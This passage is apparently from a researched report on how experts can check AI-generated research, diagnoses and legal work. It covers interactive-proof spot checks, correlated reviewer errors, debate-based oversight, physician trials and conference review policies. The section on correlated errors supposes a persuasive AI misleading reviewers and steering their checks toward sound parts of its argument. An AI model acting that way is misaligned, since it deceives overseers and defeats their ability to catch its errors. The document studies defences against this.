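which gives p = 0.7 if they do better than chance. A lone specialist would then be wrong about three times in ten, and a majority of five would be right about 84% of the time.

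Even this may be too generous. Five people who judged ten pairs of reports by tossing coins would agree with each other 50% of the time on average, and would reach at least 58% agreement about one time in eleven. Agreement can also come from a shared taste for polished writing, which would not show which research was better. If neither report was better, or if the specialists had different but reasonable priorities, there was no error for anyone to catch.

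An AI judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with individual specialists 68% of the time, more often than the specialists agreed with each other. Under the same assumptions, this would make the AI right 95% of the time. But the 95% confidence interval for its agreement runs from 54% to 80%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 60% to an impossible 125%. The study therefore can't establish that the AI was the better judge, but it does suggest that a single expert's verdict on AI-written research is noisy.

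### Review as an interactive proof

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask when a person can safely accept a claim whose supporting argument they could not have produced. They borrow from interactive proofs, a part of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a prover of unlimited ability. In their version, a human reviewer runs a series of checks on the AI's claim, rejects it as soon as one fails, and accepts it once enough have passed.

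Two error rates determine how well this works. One is q, an upper limit on how often a check passes a false claim when the reviewer performs it correctly. The other is how often the reviewer performs a check wrongly, which is at most 1 − c if the reviewer performs at least a share c of checks correctly. A round exposes a false claim if the reviewer does the check properly and the check reveals the problem, so the chance that a false claim passes is at most

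1 − c(1 − q).

For example, suppose an AI claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. The reviewer can choose a random column of zeros and ones, multiply B by it, multiply A by the result, and compare the answer with C times the same column. If C is wrong, the two answers differ at least half the time, whatever the AI says, so q is 0.5. For tables with 100 rows and columns, one check takes about 30,000 multiplications, compared with a million for multiplying A and B the usual way.

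The table below compares a reviewer who performs 95% of checks correctly with one who performs 99% correctly. It assumes that the AI always supplies what the reviewer asks for.

| Checks passed before accepting | False claims accepted, at most (95% reviewer) | True claims accepted, at least (95% reviewer) | False claims accepted, at most (99% reviewer) | True claims accepted, at least (99% reviewer) |
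|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 95.0% | 50.5% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 27.6% | 90.3% | 25.5% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 85.7% | 12.9% | 97.0% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 81.5% | 6.5% | 96.1% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 77.4% | 3.3% | 95.1% |

Both reviewers need five checks to accept fewer than 5% of false claims. The more reliable one accepts only slightly fewer false claims but may reject far fewer true ones, at most 5% instead of 23%. If expertise makes people better at carrying out checks, its main benefit in this example is that they reject fewer good arguments.

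These figures are worst cases because they assume that every mistake by the reviewer passes a false claim or fails a true one. Zhang and colleagues also compare five such checks with a single attempt to redo the whole multiplication, using the same total effort. In their example, the five checks keep false acceptance to 3.3%, within the 5% target. The single attempt misses the target at 6.2% because the larger task leaves more room for mistakes. But they assumed these error rates, and the single attempt also meets the target if they halve its assumed difficulty. Their simulations used a second AI as the verifier, so they don't measure how reliably people perform the checks.

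The multiplication check works well because it combines all the numbers, so even one wrong entry has a good chance of affecting the result. Many arguments can't be checked this way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an AI that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one. A reviewer who checks requirements at random, and never makes a mistake, needs 299 checks to bring the chance of missing the conflict below 5%. Checking all 100 in order would be quicker. Spot checks are therefore a poor defence when a single bad step ruins a long argument, as it can in a proof or a legal opinion.

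For diagnosis and policy, the bigger obstacle is that nobody knows q. The model needs a limit that holds however the AI responds. A hospital could measure how often a second look at a scan has exposed wrong diagnoses, but a persuasive AI may make errors, or defend them, in ways those past cases didn't include.

### When errors are correlated

The guarantees that Zhang and colleagues prove require both error limits to hold in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Correlated errors can break this condition, although the rounds don't have to be independent.

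Suppose the reviewer who performs 95% of checks correctly doesn't make occasional slips. Instead, on 5% of claims the reviewer misunderstands what a pass looks like and passes every check, and on the other 95% of claims the reviewer makes no mistakes. The average rate of error is the same, but after n checks the share of false claims accepted can be as high as

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5ⁿ.

| Checks passed | False claims accepted, if the limits hold in every round | False claims accepted, if misunderstandings persist |
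|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 5.1% |

More checks can't bring the last column below 5%, because a reviewer who misunderstands the test will repeat the mistake in every check. If a false claim passes five checks, there is a 63% chance that the reviewer has misunderstood the test, so the chance of performing the sixth check correctly is 37% rather than the assumed 95%.

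The programs that checked the Riemann proof had different authors and used different programming languages, so they were less likely to share a bug.

A persuasive AI could create correlated errors itself. It might convince the reviewer in the first round that a suspicious pattern is normal, which would help it in every later check. It could also steer the reviewer's questions toward the sound parts of its argument. Zhang and colleagues propose mixing in random checks that the AI can't influence. If half the rounds in the multiplication example use the random check and the other half reveal nothing, q rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the 95% reviewer needs 12 rounds instead of five. The guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims then drops to 54%.

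### When the AI is more able than the reviewer

Some checks work however capable the AI is. The three points in the Jacobian counterexample map to the same point whoever found them, and the interactive-proof model limits the chance of accepting a false claim even when the prover has unlimited computing power. A reviewer who relies on noticing that something seems wrong doesn't have this protection.

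Engels and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI models oversee other AI models in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in computer code. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success fell under every method as the overseen model grew stronger. Success probably also falls when the overseers are human experts, at least where a reviewer has to find the flaw unaided, though it may not fall by the same amount.

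One possible reason is that stronger systems make fewer of the mistakes that reviewers are good at catching. In this invented example, each wrong argument contains one error, and an expert catches 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones.

| Per 100 arguments | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong because of an obvious error | 25 | 1 |
| Wrong because of a subtle error | 5 | 9 |
| Share of wrong arguments the expert catches | 78% | 27% |
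| Wrong arguments the expert accepts | 6.5 | 7.3 |

The stronger AI is wrong a third as often, but the expert accepts slightly more wrong arguments, even though the expert's skill hasn't changed. An organisation that measured its reviewers on the weaker system would greatly overestimate the share of errors they would catch in the stronger one. The lower catch rate may be acceptable, because the AI now supplies 20 more right arguments per hundred, but it becomes a disaster if the remaining errors are unusually harmful or if the AI has an incentive to make those particular errors.

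A second AI can point out flaws, but the reviewer still has to check what it says. In two of the five pairings of AI debaters and judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge checked the answer much less often once a critic joined, and treated the critic's objection as testimony. Debate gave no benefit in those pairings, but the critics also lacked the advantage in accuracy that debate needs, so the experiment can't show which problem was the cause.

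### Whether missed errors come to light later

Mathematicians do find errors after publication. By mid-November 2026, three of OpenAI's October papers had been retracted over a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. A 2019 proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture also turned out to be flawed. Errors in the classification of finite simple groups lasted much longer, some apparently for decades, even though the theorem was famous and other mathematicians relied on it.

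Errors can surface when other people build on a result. If each person has a 10% chance of noticing an error, it has about a 12% chance of surviving 20 users, compared with 90% if only one person ever uses the result. A release of hundreds of papers leaves fewer readers for each one, so more errors should survive for longer. AI can also help catch errors. Axiom's agents, for example, went through arguments that few people would have had the patience to recheck.

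Tests can expose weaknesses that readers overlook. In a study by Artiles and colleagues, ten specialists rated ideas before the pipeline ran any experiments. Random combinations of concepts, written up by an AI, scored 3.75 for overall quality, close to the 4.03 for the best-rated ideas and slightly above the 3.68 for the ideas Gemini chose. After the pipeline ran the experiments and wrote its reports, the random ideas came last by a wide margin. The experiments may have shown that those ideas didn't work, but GPT-5.5 judged the reports, so the change could also reflect a difference in taste between the AI and the specialists.

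Outside mathematics and experimental research, there may be no clear sign that an expert has missed an error. The physicians studied by Vinas and colleagues saw whether each of 60 patients recovered and still tended to believe an AI's meaningless labels. If a town closes its main street, no one can observe what would have happened if it had stayed open, so neither rising nor falling sales can settle whether the AI's argument was sound. The lack of clear feedback also makes it harder for experts to improve. In the puzzle conversations, people learned to distrust a misleading AI only when someone told them the correct answers.

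## How expert review can be arranged, and what each arrangement needs

Even if experts get little feedback, their employers can change what the experts see first, what comes with the AI's answer, and how many answers each expert has to check.

| Arrangement | Failure it addresses | Cost in expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert answers before seeing the AI's answer | The AI's answer displaces the expert's own | A full judgement of every case, then a comparison |
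| AI answers first | The expert overlooks a possibility | Usually the least per case |
| Expert and AI answer separately, then compare | One copies the other's mistake | A full judgement of every case, plus time to settle disagreements |
| A confidence signal accompanies each AI answer | The expert checks good and bad answers equally hard | Little per case, but someone has to test the signal |
| Whoever submits AI-assisted work must explain it | Reviewers receive work that nobody has understood | Moves some work from reviewers to submitters |
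| Experts check a sample in depth | Quick checks miss subtle errors | A lot per item, for few items |

### Who answers first

A physician who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI software auditors that also summarises research on people, reports that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance.

Having experts record their own judgement before they see the AI's advice doesn't eliminate over-reliance. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts judged images alone and then with AI advice, and wrong advice overturned correct first judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure made the resulting errors worse but no more frequent. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI grew steadily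 less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve the physicians' overall accuracy. It could still have helped them reject wrong advice, if they also rejected more right advice and the two effects cancelled out.

Experts may ignore an AI's suggestion once they have settled on an answer, which is the argument for showing them the suggestion first. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards.

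Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026). Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted their answers into the AI and could revise them. In both groups, the AI could also compare its analysis with the physician's, criticise each diagnosis and discuss the case.

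| | Average score | Gain over conventional resources (95% confidence interval) | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% | – | – |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then physician | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15.0) | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – | – |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher. But that test was one of several secondary comparisons, and it seems to have treated each physician's cases as independent.

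The trial shows better average results, but it doesn't show that physicians caught AI errors. The researchers planted no errors and did not report how physicians responded when the AI was wrong. Physicians who only moved toward the AI's answers would have produced the same averages. The AI alone scored 12 points higher than physicians with conventional resources. The AI-first group closed about 83% of that gap, and the physician-first group about 57%. Neither group scored higher than the AI alone, which they might have done if they had kept its good answers and corrected its bad ones.

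One physician noticed that the AI had reported a fever in a patient whose recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold, and the AI conceded the point. In the physician-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the AI's input and fell in 12. In those 12 cases, physicians may have followed bad advice or changed good answers for unrelated reasons. The conventional score came from this group's first answers, and nobody reconsidered a case without AI, so some of the 6.8-point gain could come from taking a second look.

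If physicians adopted weaker advice as readily as this AI's, the better order would depend on whether the AI outperformed them. The table below applies the 83% and 57% to AIs of different quality, for physicians who score 75% alone.

| AI's own score | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 85% | 82% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 54% | 61% |

By this estimate, answering first lowers scores by three points when the AI is good and raises them by six or seven when it is bad. These figures are only illustrative, because the difference between 83% and 57% may be due to chance. But a hospital that chose an order based on average scores with a good AI could easily choose the one that does more damage when the AI fails.

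Having physicians form their own opinion first also takes time. The physician-first group took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure. Both increases are small compared with the ten minutes a case took, but these physicians had complete written cases, whereas forming an independent opinion on a ward can mean examining the patient.

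### Keeping the two opinions independent

Agreement between an expert and an AI is reassuring only if neither has copied the other. Suppose each is right on 80% of two-choice questions and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, they agree on 68 and are both wrong on four, so an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If the AI instead copies the expert on half the questions, they agree on 84 and are both wrong on 12. Agreed answers are then right only 86% of the time, and checking disagreements would miss three times as many errors.

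Everett and colleagues found signs that the AI copied physicians' diagnoses. They had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but its input already included the physician's list. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them. When the AI went first, its list included all three diagnoses that a physician in the other group had given for the same case only 3% of the time. A hospital could largely prevent this copying by running the AI on the case file alone and adding the physician's answer afterwards.

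Bihorac, a physician who teaches AI in medicine, recommends that hospitals ask for a demonstration before buying a diagnostic tool. The physician and the AI would each record an impression of the same case before seeing the other's, and the seller would then show what happens when they disagree. This arrangement takes the most work when there are disagreements. In the example with independent errors, the expert and the AI disagree on 32 questions out of 100, and someone has to settle each one, perhaps by questioning the AI or asking a second expert.

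A written record of both opinions may also make experts less willing to disagree with the AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If doctors expect to be held liable for overruling a correct AI but not for following a wrong one, they have a reason to defer even when they doubt its answer. A hospital that wants independent judgement would therefore need to protect doctors who disagree for good reasons but turn out to be wrong.

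Independent review also needs people who can still reach a diagnosis unaided. Bihorac describes an experiment with fourth-year medical students in China that compared an AI that gave answers on request with one that only asked students to explain their reasoning. A week after the researchers withdrew both tools, 24.6% of students who had started with the questioning AI solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers and 9% of those who had practised without AI. A single case can't show much about lasting skill, but the results suggest that practising with an AI that questions them may prepare future reviewers better than practising without AI.

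### Warning the expert about particular answers

An expert with limited time needs to know which AI answers deserve suspicion. Qazi's team tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, after finding that planted errors misled AI-trained physicians. They gave 72 other AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the physicians could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors.

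Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, followed by a confidence rating and a coloured light for each case. The rating was the average output of three language models from different families. Under the registered plan, the light was red if the rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

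Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This average covers all six cases, and the trial's abstract gives no separate results for right and wrong recommendations. Because there were three of each, the two effects must average 7.6 points if physicians finished all their cases:

effect on wrong recommendations = 15.2 − effect on right recommendations.

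If the warnings made no difference when ChatGPT was right, they raised scores by 15.2 points when it was wrong. That would be just over half of the 28 points by which planted errors seem to have lowered physicians' scores in the team's earlier trial. If the warnings also made physicians doubt good advice, and so lowered their scores by five points when ChatGPT was right, they raised scores by 20.2 points when it was wrong. If they raised scores by 7.6 points in both cases, physicians may just have worked more carefully. Only separate results for right and wrong advice could show whether the warnings increased selective resistance.

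The average also doesn't show which part of the nudge worked. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of describing an AI's performance in a study of 272 participants. Describing the AI's record on earlier cases like the current one improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, while stating its overall accuracy did not. If physicians respond the same way, the coloured light probably did more than the reminder of ChatGPT's usual accuracy.

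A confidence signal can itself be wrong, and a falsely reassuring one is the more dangerous kind because it tells the expert to relax. Suppose physicians without a signal catch half of an AI's wrong recommendations. With one, they catch 80% of the wrong recommendations marked red but only 20% of those marked green. If the signal marks a share s of wrong recommendations red, physicians catch

0.8s + 0.2(1 − s).

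When the signal marks 90% of wrong recommendations red, physicians catch 74% of them. When it marks only 30% red, they catch 38%, fewer than they would with no signal at all. In this example, the signal has to mark at least half of the wrong recommendations red before it helps. Marking good recommendations red also does harm, because physicians waste time on them or reject them, and may eventually ignore red signals.

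Such a signal probably catches planted errors more easily than the errors ChatGPT makes unprompted. Bihorac describes a planted error from the team's earlier trial, in which a woman had drooping eyelids and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and cited an electrical test of the muscles that was not in the case file. Another language model could easily detect the antibodies and the missing test. Other models are more likely to miss ChatGPT's unprompted errors, because they have learned from much of the same text. All three might then agree on the wrong diagnosis, which would turn the light green.

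The AI's record on similar past cases doesn't depend on other models agreeing with it. But someone has to establish the correct answers to those cases, and an unusual case may have no close precedent. A relevant record would therefore be least available for the arguments that go furthest beyond what the expert knows.

### When reviewers receive too much

All these arrangements depend on experts having time to consider each case. The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, feared that their reviewers would not have enough. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. The conference received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. For 2027, the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more if they did nothing,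 and STOC's public list showed 1,665.

The programme committee has 99 members. If every paper needed three reviews and the members wrote them all, each member would write about 50, compared with 24 for 800 papers. Outside reviewers do some of this work, but they come from the same small field.

The committee limited each author to five submissions. This restrains prolific authors but not large numbers of people who each submit one AI-written paper. ICLR, a machine learning conference, set a looser limit of 20 papers for most authors but allowed only one from anyone who had never published at a major AI conference. That limits one-off submitters more directly, but it also keeps newcomers from submitting a second good paper, and neither rule helps reviewers decide whether a paper is right.

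STOC also required a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. The *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to prepare their slides with AI, but a human author has to give the talk. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

This tests whether an author can explain the work coherently, which would be difficult for someone who has only pasted a question into a chatbot. It also moves some of the effort from reviewers to authors, who may find mistakes while preparing to explain a proof. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which would take almost 700 hours to play through once.

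The video can't show that a theorem is true. An author who believes an AI's false proof could explain it clearly and sincerely. An author can also rehearse an explanation an AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why a step holds. Live questions would test understanding better but would take far more of the reviewers' time.

The rule can also lead reviewers to reject a correct proof because its author explains it badly, since they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. That makes sense for a conference, where people come to hear talks and ask questions, but it would make less sense for a body whose only purpose was to find out which results were true.

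The video may not correct an error in the paper or supply a missing proof, and the STOC call for papers requires proofs complete enough for readers to fully verify the main claims. But reviewers don't have to read past the first twelve pages. If the AI's mistake is on page 40, an excellent video and a clear introduction might make a busy reviewer less likely to look for it. The committee allows reviewers to use language models to help check papers but expects them to make their own judgements.

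### Checking everything or checking a sample

An organisation with too little expert time can check every output quickly or a few of them thoroughly. The comparison below uses invented figures for a law firm whose AI writes 1,000 contract summaries a month:

- 50 of the summaries are wrong, and experts have 100 hours to find them.
- A quick check takes six minutes, catches 45% of wrong summaries and rejects 5% of right ones.
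- A deep check takes an hour, catches 90% of wrong summaries and rejects 1% of right ones.
- The firm holds all the summaries until the checks are finished, then releases every one that the experts have not rejected.

The 45% comes from the mammogram experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, where very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of images correctly despite a wrong suggestion. Lawyers might do much better or worse. The last column adds a warning signal that flags half of the wrong summaries and about 8% of the right ones, or 100 summaries in total.

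| | Quick check of all 1,000 | Deep check of 100 chosen at random | Deep check of the 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries examined | 50 | 5 | 25 |
| Wrong summaries stopped | 22.5 | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Wrong summaries released | 27.5 | 45.5 | 27.5 |
| Right summaries rejected | 47.5 | About 1 | About 1 |

The random sample is a poor choice if the firm only wants to stop individual errors this month, because its experts examine the summaries well but never see 90% of the errors. Quick checks stop five times as many errors as the sample does, but they also reject 47 or 48 good summaries, which somebody then has to rewrite or defend. Deep checks of all 1,000 summaries would stop 45 errors but take ten times as many hours.

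The random sample is better for estimating how often the AI is wrong. After a month of quick checks, the firm knows that its experts caught about 22 errors, but not whether they missed five or 500. If deep checks find five errors in a random 100, the firm can estimate that at least 1.6% to 11.3% of all summaries are wrong. That range is wide, but it narrows as the samples accumulate over the months. Deep checks can also give experts feedback on the correct answers, which they rarely get from ordinary work.

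Sampling can stop more errors than checking everything quickly if many errors have the same cause. Suppose 25 of the 50 wrong summaries misread the same kind of clause in a way that quick checks never reveal, while quick checks catch 90% of the other 25. Checking everything quickly then stops 22.5 errors. The random sample has about a 90% chance of exposing at least one of these misreadings. If the firm then searches for that clause in every contract and corrects all 25 summaries, sampling stops about 25 errors on average. This advantage disappears if the firm has to release each summary immediately, or if the errors have nothing in common.

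If the firm checks only flagged summaries, it can't tell how many errors the signal misses, even though this seems the best use of 100 hours in the table. The firm could instead spend 80 hours on flagged summaries and 20 on a random sample of the rest. It would stop about four fewer errors a month, but over a year its experts would examine 240 unflagged summaries, about seven of them wrong, and learn that roughly one in 36 unflagged summaries contains an error.
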